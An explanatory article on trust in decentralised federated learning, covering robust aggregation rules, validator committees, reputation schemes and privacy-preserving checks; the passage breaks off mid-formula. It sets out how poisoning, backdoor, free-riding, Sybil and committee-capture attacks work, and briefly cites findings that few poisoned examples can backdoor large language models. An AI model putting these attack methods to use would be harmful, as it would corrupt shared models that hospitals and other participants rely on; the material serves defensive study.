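# Trust in decentralised federated learning: validator committees, reputation and economic incentives

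## What does the central server do in federated learning, and what must replace it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay on many separate machines. A phone maker can use it to improve a keyboard's word suggestions without collecting what people type, and a group of hospitals can use it to train a model on scans that they are not allowed to pool. The machines send changes to the model instead of data, and a central server combines those changes. Decentralised federated learning is an attempt to do this without the server. This is difficult because whoever runs the server also decides who may take part and whose work counts, and the other participants have to trust those decisions.

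### One round of training

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model makes fewer errors on examples. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the term federated learning at Google, along with an algorithm called federated averaging. It runs in rounds, and Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, set out the usual steps:

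1. The server selects some of the available participants. If they are phones, it might take only those that are idle, plugged in and on free wi-fi.
2. The selected participants, here called workers, download the current parameters and a training program.
3. Each worker trains the model on its own data, often for several passes.
4. The workers send their results back. The server may stop waiting for slow ones once enough have reported.
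5. The server combines the results into the next shared model, and a new round begins.

The combining step is a weighted average:

w(t+1) = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k denotes the parameters that worker k sends back, n_k the number of training examples it holds, and n the total number of examples across the workers in the round. Suppose one hospital has 100 examples and finishes local training with a parameter at 2.0, while another has 300 examples and finishes with the same parameter at 4.0. The server weights these values by one quarter and three quarters, so the new shared value is 3.5. It does this for every parameter.

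A worker can also send only its update, which is the difference between the model it received and the model it ended with. Gabrielli, Di Pietro and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Decentralized Federated Learning* that this gives the same result. When an update sums up many local training steps, researchers call it a pseudo-gradient. The party that combines the updates is the aggregator. In ordinary federated learning, the aggregator is the server.

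### The server's jobs

McMahan and colleagues were candid that "some trust of the server coordinating the training is still required". How much trust depends on the job.

The server's operator can abuse even the choice of participants, by shutting out a rival or letting in accomplices, and the workers cannot see the list of candidates.

Plain federated averaging does not check updates, and McMahan and colleagues put corrupted updates beyond the scope of their paper. A server that checks updates has to look at them individually, and an individual update can reveal the data used to compute it. In a simple language model that only counts words, the non-zero entries of an update can reveal exactly which words the user typed. Workers who want the server to catch cheats must therefore also trust it to keep their data private.

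When a central server combines the updates, participants must trust that its operator computed the announced average correctly and left nobody out. The server must also stay up, since training stops when it fails. An operator could also deliberately damage the model by publishing altered parameters.

The server also keeps the record of who contributed what, and payment may depend on that record. Cai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain-Empowered Federated Learning*, write that participants may suspect someone has tampered with their contributions or miscounted them, reducing their reputation and reward. Reputation here means a score computed from past conduct, which ordinarily only the server holds. The original scheme did not include payment. Kim, Park and colleagues (2018), in *Blockchained On-Device Federated Learning*, objected that a device with many examples contributes more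 than the others but gets nothing extra for it, so its owner has little reason to join.

Outside the training rounds, somebody also has to choose the model, the training algorithm and its settings, and find out what went wrong when training fails. Avent and colleagues note that a central authority may still do all this in a system with no server, and later designs have kept such an authority. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for training language models over the internet with no central machine driving the training. Yet a single component called the Authorizer admits every participant, and the researchers' company hosts the services that save and monitor the model. Assessing a "decentralised" design therefore involves checking which of the server's jobs have moved, and to whom.

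### Why an average needs a guard

Suppose three workers with equal amounts of data send updates of 1.0, 1.2 and 0.8 for one parameter. The average is 1.0. If a fourth worker, also with the same amount of data, sends −27, the sum falls to −24 and the average to −6. The shared model then moves a long way in the wrong direction, even though three of the four workers did their job.

*Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proves that an attacker who knows the other updates can make the average equal any target U. With n updates in total, the attacker sends n × U minus the sum of the others. For four workers, a target of −6 and other updates that sum to 3, this is −24 − 3, which gives the figure of −27. The proof also covers every fixed set of non-zero weights. An attacker who cannot see the other updates has less precise control but can still wreck the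 result by sending a large enough number.

A dishonest worker can also gain influence by overstating how many examples it holds, because the server weights each update by that number but never sees the data and so cannot check it. If three honest workers hold 100 examples each and a fourth claims 10,000, the fourth gets about 97% of the total weight.

An obvious guard is to use the median, the middle value, instead of the average. For 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and −27 the median is 0.9, which is close to the honest workers' values. Blanchard and colleagues proposed a more elaborate rule, Krum, which picks the update closest to its neighbours. These rules rely on honest updates resembling one another, but in federated learning they may not, because a phone's data reflect one person's habits and a hospital's data reflect its own patients. Researchers call such data non-IID (not independent and identically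 distributed), meaning that the distribution differs from one participant to another. A clinic that treats a rare disease may send an honest update that lies far from all the rest, and a rule based only on distance will discard it along with the attacks.

### Attackers, idlers and fake crowds

Poisoning means sending updates meant to damage the model or plant hidden behaviour in it. The attacker can mislabel its training examples and then train as instructed, or alter the parameters directly. The −27 above is a crude example of direct alteration, and a careful attacker would send a value much closer to 1.0.

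Free-riding is collecting the reward or the finished model without doing the work. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, named the problem and described participants with no data who make up plausible updates. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, observed that the simplest method is to send back the model unchanged. In the example this amounts to an update of zero, and the average of 1.0, 1.2, 0.8 and 0 is 0.75. Training slows down but still moves in the right direction, and Fraboni and colleagues proved that it can converge to the model the honest workers would have produced, which the free-rider then gets without contributing. A simple check catches an unchanged model, so free-riders have reason to disguise it, for example by adding noise. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025)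 describes another disguise, in which they subtract one earlier shared model from another and submit the difference, which looks much like a real update. The same survey separates free-riders who lack data or computing power from selfish ones who have both but prefer not to use them.

In a Sybil attack, one actor poses as many participants, which defeats defences that give each participant equal weight. If the sender of −27 registers four times alongside the three honest workers, the median of the seven updates is −27.

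The right defence depends on what kind of participant the designers expect. A Byzantine participant may behave in any way, including sabotage that leaves it worse off. The term comes from the study of unreliable computer networks and also covers accidental faults, such as a stalled machine. Blanchard and colleagues assume that Byzantine workers have full knowledge of the system and can conspire. A rational participant breaks the rules only when it gains by doing so, typically by free-riding. A well-designed payment might prevent free-riding, but it would not stop a saboteur who is happy to lose money. The distinction is less clear when the gain comes from outside the system. A competitor who profits from a spoiled model is rational, but that profit does not appear in the system's accounts.

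Designs without a trusted server therefore tend to rely on one of two assumptions. The first is an honest majority, meaning that more than a stated share of those who vote on updates follow the protocol. The second is that participants respond to money, so a design can make honesty the most profitable choice. Many designs combine the two.

### What a ledger can and cannot do

Many proposals hand some of the server's jobs to a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. Each block of entries carries a digital fingerprint of the block before it, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from there on. The computers agree on the next block through a fixed procedure called consensus. Only approved participants may join a permissioned system, while anyone may join a permissionless one.

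A smart contract is a program that runs on such a ledger. Every computer that maintains the ledger can run it and get the same result, so no single operator can quietly change the outcome. The contract can pick participants by a published rule, average their updates or release a payment.

Stake is whatever gives a participant weight in the system. On Ethereum, a public blockchain, it is money that a participant deposits and can lose for breaking the rules, a penalty known as slashing. *Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018), an early design for learning without a server, uses the word for credit that a participant earns by contributing accepted updates or helping to run the system. Either kind weakens a Sybil attack, because splitting one stake among a hundred false names does not increase the total.

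This machinery can show when an update was recorded and that nobody has changed it since, but not whether the update is good. In Kim and colleagues' design, the computers that maintain the ledger, called miners, "verify" updates before recording them, but only by comparing the number of examples a device claims with the time it spent computing. A device that spends the right amount of time training on mislabelled examples would pass. *Beyond Centralized AI* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in Swarm Learning, a 2021 system for medical institutions. A smart contract appoints a temporary leader to combine the updates, but the system has no mechanism for verifying them. A contract could reward only updates that improve the model's accuracy, but somebody would still have to supply the test examples and measure the accuracy, and the participants would have to trust whoever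 did this. Participants who do this work are called validators, and a small group of them chosen to decide for everyone in a round is called a committee.

A ledger also has drawbacks. In Kim and colleagues' scheme, every block holds the updates of all the devices, so its size grows with both the size of the model and the number of participants. On public blockchains the contents are visible by default, which conflicts with federated learning's aim of protecting private data. Gabrielli and colleagues conclude that a blockchain should be an optional component, justified by a concrete need such as auditing or settling payments. Practice has partly moved in this direction. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model over the internet, using a blockchain to coordinate the participants but keeping the updates in ordinary cloud storage.

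### From federated averaging to the first blockchain designs

The main ideas appeared within about four years. McMahan and colleagues published federated averaging in 2016, and Blanchard and colleagues showed in 2017 how easily an average can be subverted. In August 2018, Kim and colleagues replaced the server with miners who recorded updates and paid devices according to the number of examples they held. Shayan and colleagues followed in November with *Biscotti*, which added a committee to vote on updates and assumed that honest participants held more than 70% of the stake. *Biscotti* still relied on a trusted authority to hand out the first block, which contained the starting model and the initial distribution of stake. In December 2019, *Privacy-Preserving Blockchain Based Federated Learning with Differential Data Sharing* rewarded both devices and miners, and *PIRATE* combined a blockchain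 with averaging methods meant to tolerate Byzantine workers. Many more proposals have followed, but use has lagged behind. Wang and colleagues reviewed the field in February 2026 and judged that most studies were still at the stage of designing frameworks.

### Three settings

The words "decentralised" and "trust" are used in situations that have little in common, so evidence from one does not necessarily apply to another.

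Some federated learning takes place among known institutions with private data, such as hospitals or banks. Avent and colleagues call this cross-silo learning and put the typical number of participants between 2 and 100. The central server has proved hard to replace in this setting. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people involved in such projects and found a single trusted coordinator in every deployment. Legal contracts set the other terms, including the training protocol and the penalties for violating it. These contracts do not block a poisoned update, but they establish whom the victim can sue. One interviewee said that outside partners wanted to deal only with the coordinator, not with each other. The sample is small, but it suggests that many of these institutions do not think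 they have the problem a validator committee would solve.

In another setting, peers exchange models directly, with no common aggregator. In gossip learning, each participant sends its model to randomly chosen others, who blend it with their own, giving more weight to the model trained on more examples. In a related method, decentralised parallel stochastic gradient descent, each participant averages its parameters with those of a few fixed neighbours and then takes a training step on its own data. There may be no single shared model at any given moment, because participants hold separate copies that only gradually converge. Each peer has to judge the models it receives by itself, and individual models that only the server would have seen are now exposed to other peers.

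The third setting is the open network of paid strangers. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) reports a language model of 1.2 billion parameters trained by contributors whom nobody had registered or approved, and Covenant-72B followed at sixty times that size. These networks pool computing power. The training text usually comes from the public web, so privacy, the original reason for federated learning, is hardly at issue. These networks barely meet the strict definition of federated learning, which requires each participant's raw data to stay at home. Trust is harder to establish here than in the other two settings because the strangers have signed no contract and can come back under another name. One advantage is that a validator can obtain the public text a worker was supposed to train on and test the update against it, which a validator among hospitals can't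 do without the right to see the scans.

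## How can anyone check an update without seeing the data behind it?

A validator in a group of hospitals receives an update, which is a long list of numbers, and has to decide whether it came from honest training on real scans without seeing the scans. It can test the updated model on its own examples, or compare the update with those from other hospitals or with its own model. Each test catches some attacks and misses others. All of them require the validator to see the update, which can reveal private data.

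### Testing on held-out examples

A validator can test an update most directly by applying it to the shared model and measuring the model's performance on labelled examples held out of training. If the model classified 900 of 1,000 held-out scans correctly before the update and only 700 after it, something is wrong with the update, even if its values look normal. Shayan and colleagues used a test of this kind, called RONI, in an early version of Biscotti. RONI rejects an update that lowers performance by more than a set amount.

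The result depends on whose examples the validator uses. A hospital that treats only adults cannot tell whether an update from a children's hospital is good, and may mark it down for shifting the model towards children. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip* (He, Karimireddy and Jaggi, 2022) raises this objection to a 2021 method in which each participant keeps only the incoming models that do well on its own data. The paper states that the method works only when everyone's data follow the same distribution.

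A common test set would settle such disagreements and let anyone repeat the measurement. *PoCQ* (Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury, 2026) describes a system called T-BFL that puts the same public dataset on every participant's machine, but notes that hospitals would struggle to assemble one because their records cannot leave the institutions that hold them. If each validator uses private examples instead, as in a design called VBFL, nobody else can confirm the accuracy figure behind its vote, and a dishonest validator can make one up.

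### Comparing updates with one another

A validator without test data can check whether an update resembles the others. The simplest way is to pick the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the rest. Blanchard and colleagues showed how two attackers can defeat this. One sends an extreme value, which drags the average of all the updates towards it, and the other sends that average. The validator then picks the second attacker's update, because no point has a smaller total squared distance to the updates than their average.

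Krum, their own rule, avoids the trap by ignoring distant updates. With n updates and at most f attackers, each update gets a score:

score(i) = sum of the squared distances from update i to its n − f − 2 nearest others

A low score means that an update has close neighbours. Krum selects the single update with the lowest score. Its guarantee requires the number of updates, n, to be greater than 2f + 2, where f is the number of attackers to be tolerated. Five updates therefore allow for one attacker, and somebody has to choose f in advance. Multi-Krum keeps several updates, often n − f, and averages them, which wastes less of the honest participants' work.

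Suppose five participants send updates of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 5.0 for one parameter, and the validator allows for one attacker. Each update's score then uses the 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 other updates nearest to it.

| Update | Two nearest others | Squared distances | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.9 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 1.1 | 1.0 and 1.2 | 0.01 + 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 1.0 and 1.1 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
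| 1.2 | 1.1 and 1.0 | 0.01 + 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 5.0 | 1.2 and 1.1 | 14.44 + 15.21 | 29.65 |

Multi-Krum drops 5.0 and averages the other four, which gives 1.05. A plain average of all five would be 1.84. The procedure is the same for a real update with thousands or billions of parameters, but the distance then combines the differences in all of them.

Multi-Krum would give the 5.0 the same score, and still reject it, if it came from an honest hospital that treats a rare disease. It is likely to reject the hospital's update in the next round too, so the model never learns from those patients. A validator that allows for one attacker also discards one update in five when there is no attacker. Shayan and colleagues, who use Multi-Krum in Biscotti, acknowledge that it could reject a peer whose data differ from everyone else's. They did not see this in their tests because they had divided the data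 evenly.

Even a group with no attackers can get a bad result. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives an example with five honest participants who hold −1, 1, −1, 1 and −1. The average is −0.2, but Krum and the median both return −1, the same result they would give without the two participants who hold 1. The paper's remedy, bucketing, shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies the rule to the group averages. Groups of two halve the variance among honest inputs, but one attacker spoils a whole group, so the share of bad inputs can double.

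A careful attacker can also stay within the normal range. In a 2019 attack called "a little is enough", the attackers estimate the average and spread of the honest updates and send something slightly off the average. In the table, an attacker could have sent the 0.9 and passed with a score of 0.05. One such update has little effect, but Karimireddy and colleagues explain that a small, consistent bias accumulates over many rounds. They also devised a "mimic" attack, in which the attackers copy one honest participant's update exactly. A validator cannot fault the content of the copy, but it gives one hospital's patients extra weight and everyone else's less.

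### Limiting size and checking direction

Clipping is milder than rejection. The aggregator shrinks any update that exceeds a size limit, then includes it in the average. With a limit of 1.5, the 5.0 in the table becomes 1.5 and the average is 1.14. The specialist hospital keeps some influence, and an attacker can do only limited damage per round.

The limit on an update's size is hard to set because it depends on how much honest updates differ, which nobody knows beforehand. Karimireddy and colleagues use a method called centred clipping, which measures size from a guess at the average update rather than from zero. It handled non-IID data well in their tests. They set the limit with a rule of thumb and left automatic adjustment as an open problem.

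A size limit doesn't stop an attacker who sends −1.1 instead of 1.1, because that update pushes the model the wrong way but has an ordinary size. Abed and colleagues therefore use two checks in their PoCQ system. One compares the size of each layer of the model's parameters with the sizes in other updates, which can expose added noise. The other can expose a reversed sign by using cosine similarity, which runs from 1 for updates pointing the same way to −1 for opposite ones.

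Normalising goes further than clipping by giving every accepted update the same size, so only direction counts. FLTrust, an earlier defence, does this. The server computes a reference update by training on a small, clean dataset of its own, discards updates that point away from the reference, and rescales the rest to the reference's size. An attacker gains nothing by sending a huge update, but can still get a malicious one accepted if it points roughly the same way as the reference.

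These checks are statistical, and an honest hospital with unusual patients can fail them. Abed and colleagues therefore limit the penalty for an odd-looking update to a temporary suspension. In PoCQ, only misconduct that the ledger proves, such as resubmitting a copied update, leads to permanent removal.

### Peers that judge by their own model

When peers exchange models without a common aggregator, each can use its own model as the point of comparison. In ClippedGossip, the method He and colleagues proposed, a peer limits how far any neighbour can pull it:

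new model = Σ W_j · (x + clip(x_j − x, τ))

Here x is the peer's own model, x_j is the model of participant j, and W_j is the weight the peer gives it. The sum includes the peer itself, and the weights add up to 1. The clip function shortens any difference longer than τ to τ. For example, a peer at 1.0 with τ = 0.5 might have two neighbours at 1.2 and 5.0, with equal weights for all three. The first neighbour is only 0.2 away, so it counts in full. The second is 4.0 away, so it counts as 1.5. The new value is (1.0 + 1.2 + 1.5) / 3, or about 1.23, compared with 2.4 under plain averaging.

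*Byzantine-Robust Gossip* (2024) objects that the theory behind ClippedGossip breaks the basic assumption that nobody knows which nodes are honest. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) describes a newer method by Gaucher and colleagues that avoids this problem. A peer first discards the neighbours furthest from it, then clips the rest with a threshold it can compute itself. *Convergence of Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Tracking via Probabilistic Edge Dropout* (2026) combines clipping around the peer's own model with randomly dropping links between peers.

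BALANCE, which Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*, introduced, accepts or ignores each neighbour outright. A peer accepts a model in round t of T if

‖own − received‖ ≤ γ · e^(−κ·t/T) · ‖own‖

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, and γ and κ are settings. The tolerance shrinks during training because honest models should grow more alike. With γ = 0.3 and κ = 1, the values Fang and colleagues used, a peer starts by accepting differences of up to 30% of its own model's length and ends at about 11%. If each model were a single number, a peer at 1.0 would accept a neighbour at 1.2 early on but reject it by the end. The peer then averages the accepted models and blends the result with its own.

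Unlike Krum, BALANCE does not require a peer to know how many of its neighbours are malicious. But the proof that BALANCE works assumes that all peers' data have the same distribution, although the experiments did not. A specialist clinic whose data differ from its neighbours' could reject their models, have its own rejected, and end up training alone. *Screen Before You Fetch* (2025) reduces the bandwidth that filters like BALANCE need by letting a peer examine a compressed version of a neighbour's model before downloading all of it, but the test still measures similarity.

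Position in the network matters too. He and colleagues showed that attackers' influence depends on the weight that honest peers give them, not on their share of all participants, because an attacker can send a different model over each link. Their example has two tightly connected groups, A and B, with a single direct link between them and one attacker connected to both. Everyone in A holds the value 0. In one scenario, everyone in B also holds 0, and the attacker pretends to be a further group that holds 1. In the other, everyone in B holds 1, and the attacker pretends to be a group that holds 0. In both scenarios, the peers in A see one group at 0 and another at 1, so they cannot tell whether the true average is 0 or 0.5.

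*Optimizing Byzantine Node Placement in Decentralized Federated Learning* (2026) found that researchers typically treat the attackers' position in the network as a secondary experimental detail. A defence that does well against randomly placed attackers may therefore fail against one at a bottleneck.

### The limit for non-IID data

The rejected hospital is not just a flaw of particular rules. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no training algorithm can avoid the problem in the worst case. Let δ be the attackers' share of the participants. Let ζ² be a bound on how far honest participants' gradients lie from the honest average, squared and averaged over those participants. A gradient gives the direction and steepness in which the model's error changes, and it is zero at the best solution. For any algorithm, there are participants for which

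expected squared gradient of the final model ≥ constant × δ × ζ²

The model therefore does not reach the best solution. Doubling the attackers' share doubles the lower bound, and doubling the differences between honest participants quadruples it. More computing power or training rounds do not help.

In a small example, nine of ten participants send 0 and the tenth sends 10. The right answer is 1 if the tenth is an honest specialist hospital and 0 if it is an attacker. The aggregator receives the same messages in both cases, so any value it chooses will be off by at least 0.5 in one of them. If the tenth participant sends 20 instead, the unavoidable error doubles to 1 and its square quadruples.

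Later work has measured individual rules against a similar limit. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule's robustness coefficient as the worst-case ratio of the squared error of the combined update to the spread of the honest updates. With f attackers among n participants, no rule can have a coefficient below f / (n − 2f). For ten participants, the minimum is 0.125 with one attacker, 0.75 with three and 2 with four. With five attackers, no guarantee is possible.

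They also gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust in this sense. Nine years earlier, Blanchard and colleagues had left open whether keeping several of the lowest-scoring updates was safe. When Multi-Krum keeps n − f updates and attackers make up less than a third of participants, its coefficient is at least four times the minimum possible for any rule, so a better rule may exist.

The bound on training describes the worst case, and Karimireddy and colleagues showed that it can be avoided if a model has enough parameters to fit every honest participant's data at once. The honest participants' gradients then all shrink to zero as training approaches the best solution, so their updates become more alike and attacks stand out. The proof still requires the differences among honest participants to be mild relative to the attackers' share. Karimireddy and colleagues also note that earlier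 researchers had overcome the problem for cases where the server holds the entire training dataset. Open networks that train on public text are closer to this case than hospitals are.

### Why a backdoor can pass an accuracy test

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. A poisoned medical model might classify ordinary scans correctly but classify any scan with a small mark in the corner as healthy. The validator's held-out scans do not have the mark, so accuracy stays the same. Even if 2 of 1,000 test scans had it, accuracy would fall by at most 0.2 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance.

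In 2024, Fang and colleagues tested a backdoor attack on a version of FLTrust in which each peer used its own model as the reference. The peers trained a model to read handwritten digits. At the worst-affected honest peer, the backdoor's trigger worked 73% of the time, but the highest test error among honest peers was 10%, the same as without an attack. Distance tests are more likely to catch a backdoor that makes an update look unusual, but an attacker can keep the update close to the rest by training mostly on correct examples. Shayan and colleagues did not design Biscotti to stop backdoors.

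Bareilles and colleagues cite 2025 research in which a nearly constant number of poisoned examples was enough to attack large language models. In *SoK*, a review of verifiable federated learning, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues (2026) point to a theoretical result that whoever trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect, because the model is indistinguishable from an honestly trained one. They conclude that inspecting a finished model is no reliable substitute for evidence about how it was trained.

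### Inspection against privacy

Every test so far requires a validator to see individual updates. Gabrielli and colleagues list the main attacks this allows. Membership inference reveals whether a particular record was in the training data, while model inversion and data reconstruction recover features of the data or whole examples.

Shayan and colleagues describe a simple way an update can reveal training images. In a fully connected network, the first layer's part of the update is proportional to the input. An observer can rescale those numbers to the range of pixel brightness and display them as a picture. If a participant trained on only a few images in that round, the picture may resemble one of them.

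Secure aggregation prevents this by hiding each update and revealing only the total. In one version, participants add masks that cancel out. Suppose three updates are 1.0, 1.2 and 5.0, and their owners add masks of 40, −25 and −15. The aggregator receives 41, −23.8 and −10. The total is still 7.2, but the aggregator can't tell that one of the updates was 5.0, so Multi-Krum can't compare the updates and a clipping rule can't measure their size.

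Another approach is to add random noise that does not cancel out. Differential privacy is the usual standard for how much noise to add. It limits how far one example, or one participant's whole dataset, can change the probability of anything an observer might see. Apart from a small chance of failure, that change is at most a factor of e^ε, so a lower ε means more privacy and more noise. Touat, Sabater and colleagues (2026) note in *Giskard* that noise added by each participant increases the variance of honest updates, which makes poisoned ones harder to detect. They also cite proofs of limits on how much privacy, robustness and accuracy a system of this type can offer at once.

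### How Biscotti checks masked updates

Biscotti's designers wanted both inspection and privacy. The committee that judges an update sees a noisy version of it, and a second committee adds up the originals without seeing any of them. A single round goes as follows:

1. Before training starts, every peer generates a list of random noise for each future round. It publishes a commitment to each list in the first block of the ledger. A commitment is a short code that fixes a value without revealing it, so nobody can change the noise later.
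2. During a round, each peer computes its update. A lottery based on its secret key then assigns it several other peers, and it adds the noise that they committed to for that round.
3. The peer sends the masked update to the verification committee, along with commitments to the original update and the noise, and proof that it used the right lottery result.
4. The committee members check that these fit together and run Multi-Krum on the masked updates. They sign the commitments of the updates that pass.
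5. A peer with signatures from a majority of the committee splits its original update into secret shares and distributes them among the aggregation committee.
6. The aggregators add up their shares, recover the total and publish the new model in the next block.

Peers commit to their noise before training so that an attacker cannot pick noise that exactly offsets the poison in its update. Otherwise, the committee would see a normal update while the poisoned original went into the model. The attacker cannot prepare such noise in advance because it does not yet know what the model, or its own update, will look like. Using other peers' noise makes the attack harder still. Each peer uses noise from several providers because a single one could have committed to zeros and conspired with a committee member to see the update without noise.

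The check in step 4 works because multiplying two of these commitments gives a commitment to the sum of their values. A toy version commits to a number x by publishing 2 to the power of x. An update of 3 gives 8 and noise of 4 gives 16. Their product is 128, or 2 to the power of 7, which matches the commitment to a masked update of 7. Real commitments use mathematics that makes it impractical to work back to the hidden number. Because multiplying commitments adds their values, anyone can also confirm that the total in a block equals the sum of the approved updates.

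Secret sharing lets aggregators total the peers' updates without seeing any single one. To share the number 5, a peer can draw the line 5 + 2x and give one aggregator its height at x = 1, which is 7, and another its height at x = 2, which is 9. Either point alone is consistent with any value at x = 0, but the two together fix the line and reveal the 5. A second peer shares the number 1 using the line 1 + 3x, which gives 4 and 7. The first aggregator adds its two shares to get 11, and the second gets 16. Those points lie on the line 6 + 5x, which reveals the total of 6 but not the 5 or the 1. Biscotti uses longer curves that encode a whole update. At least half of the aggregators must combine their shares to recover anything, but if that many collude, they can expose an individual peer's update.

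Shayan and colleagues state most of the scheme's limits themselves. The noise blurs the distances that Multi-Krum needs, and in their tests the filter stopped working at ε = 1 and below. They left noise out of the published total to preserve accuracy, so the total can show what a typical member of a class looks like, which is a problem if the class is one person's face. They considered only attackers who mislabel examples, so the design does not cover backdoors or attackers who adapt to Multi-Krum. They also doubted that the scheme would scale to models with millions of parameters. Committing to all the noise in advance requires a fixed number of rounds and a known list of peers, which is hard to reconcile with Biscotti's aim of letting peers join at any time.

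### Newer checks on hidden updates

Giskard (Touat and colleagues, June 2026) replaces the noisy inspection with a calculation on values that stay hidden. It uses secure multi-party computation, which lets several parties compute a result without revealing their inputs to each other. Comparing and sorting hidden numbers is slow, so Giskard finds the median by counting instead.

If everyone knows that the five updates in the table lie between −8 and 8, the protocol can find their median by counting how many fall at or below a series of values. None are at most 0, so the median is higher. Four are at most 4, so the median is at most 4. Four are also at most 2, but only two are at most 1, so the median lies between 1 and 2. Each count halves the range, and eleven counts are enough to locate the median to within 0.01. Each participant contributes only a hidden 0 or 1 to each count, and the protocol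 checks that it is one or the other. The 5.0 therefore has no more influence than any other value above the median.

Small committees arranged in a tree add up the answers, so no participant has to communicate with everyone else. They reveal only the total, with noise added for privacy. They add the noise once per count instead of once per participant, so it harms accuracy less. The guarantee holds if fewer than a quarter of the participants are Byzantine and the attacker cannot choose new accomplices once the protocol has begun. The procedure must run for every parameter. Because the result is an approximate median, an honest specialist hospital loses influence much as it would under Multi-Krum. Giskard also doesn't identify who sent the 5.0, so a system that pays or penalises individuals would need another source of evidence.

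Other systems attach evidence to the hidden values. A zero-knowledge proof relies on cryptography to convince others that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor that runs a program in isolation and signs a statement identifying that program. Its security depends on the chip's maker and on hardware that researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack.

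Rizzini and colleagues reviewed both approaches in systems with a central aggregator and sorted them by what they can show. Methods for showing that the aggregator combined the updates by the announced rule are comparatively mature. It also appears feasible for a participant to show that it used data it had committed to earlier, or that it left out the records of a patient who withdrew consent, but few systems do this. Proving that a participant carried out the whole training procedure correctly takes a lot of computation and rarely works at the scale of modern models.

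Even a complete proof of this kind would not establish the quality of the data. A hospital could commit to a set of mislabelled scans, train on them exactly as instructed and produce a valid proof of the training. Abed and colleagues criticise FedPoP for this, because it proves that a participant did the training but cannot tell legitimate data from corrupted data. Validators still have to judge whether the update is worth including, and they may have their own reasons to judge badly.

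## How does a committee of validators replace the server, and how large must it be?

A single validator with the final say over updates would have much the same power as the server, so participants would have to trust it just as much. Many designs therefore share the decision among a committee, whose honest members can outvote a dishonest one. This works only while dishonest members hold less than a certain share of the votes. Whether they stay below that threshold depends on how the system chooses members and how many it chooses.

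### A round of BFLC

Li, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *A Blockchain-based Decentralized Federated Learning Framework with Committee Consensus*, proposed an early and fairly simple design called BFLC. It runs on a permissioned ledger whose first block holds a model with random parameters. A round goes as follows:

1. Workers download the newest model from the ledger and train it on their own data.
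2. They send their updates to the committee. Its members do not train in that round, so they can use their own data for testing.
3. Each member measures how accurate the model is with each update. The median of the members' results becomes the update's score.
4. The committee records the updates that qualify on the ledger, along with their scores and the senders' addresses.
5. Once the ledger holds enough updates, a smart contract triggers the aggregation. The committee combines the updates and records the next shared model.
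6. The contract gives the seats on the next committee to the workers with the highest scores. The old members have no scores from this round, so they cannot serve twice in a row.

Because the score is a median, a few false reports cannot move it far, but a dishonest majority of the committee can set it.

A committee also saves work. With 54 workers and 36 committee members, each round takes 54 × 36 = 1,944 evaluations. Li and colleagues put the number at 90², or 8,100, if all 90 participants check everything.

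BFLC leaves some of the server's jobs to "managers", the participants who start the project, rather than to the committee. Managers decide which devices may join, and turn away any that the community has expelled for misconduct. They also collect a fee from every device for access to the model, hold the money, and pay out rewards after each round according to the scores. A manager could shut out a rival or withhold a payment, as a server's operator could, and the committee has no part in either decision.

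### Does an honest first committee keep later ones honest?

Li and colleagues argue that if more than half of the first committee is honest, no malicious participant can join a later one. A harmful update needs the support of more than half the committee. Members earn their seats with high scores, so malicious members would have needed help from a malicious majority on the previous committee, which would have needed the same help from the one before it. This would require a malicious majority on the first committee, which contradicts the assumption that most of its members are honest.

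This assumes that malicious participants always submit malicious updates. An attacker can instead train honestly, earn a high score from honest validators, join the committee and only then start voting for poisoned updates.

The paper separately considers attackers who behave well until they hold more than half the seats. It assumes that all participants perform about equally well, so that an election by score amounts to a random draw. With 1,000 participants, the attackers' chance of success is negligible unless they make up more than about half of the total. But a community of 1,000 can have large committees, and small committees are much easier to capture. Participants may also perform unequally, and an attacker whose data are unusually good, or resemble the current members' data, could win more than its share of seats.

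Election by score can also make a capture permanent, because the scores that are meant to keep attackers out come from the previous committee. If attackers win 11 of 20 seats, they can give top scores to 11 accomplices among the workers, who take over in the next round and give the first 11 top scores in turn. An attacker with 22 participants could keep control indefinitely, however many honest participants there were.

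*Enhancing Split Learning with Sharded and Blockchain-Enabled SplitFed Approaches* (2025) reports tests of a later committee design against elected members who deliberately voted for the worst updates. These attackers also poisoned their own training data, so the tests do not cover attackers who train well until they are elected.

### The risk of drawing a captured committee

Biscotti draws its committees at random, giving each peer a chance in proportion to its stake. Shayan and colleagues calculated the risk that attackers win a majority. If they hold a share s of the stake and the committee has k members, the probability is

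p = Σ C(k, i) · s^i · (1 − s)^(k − i), summed over every whole number i from just above k/2 up to k

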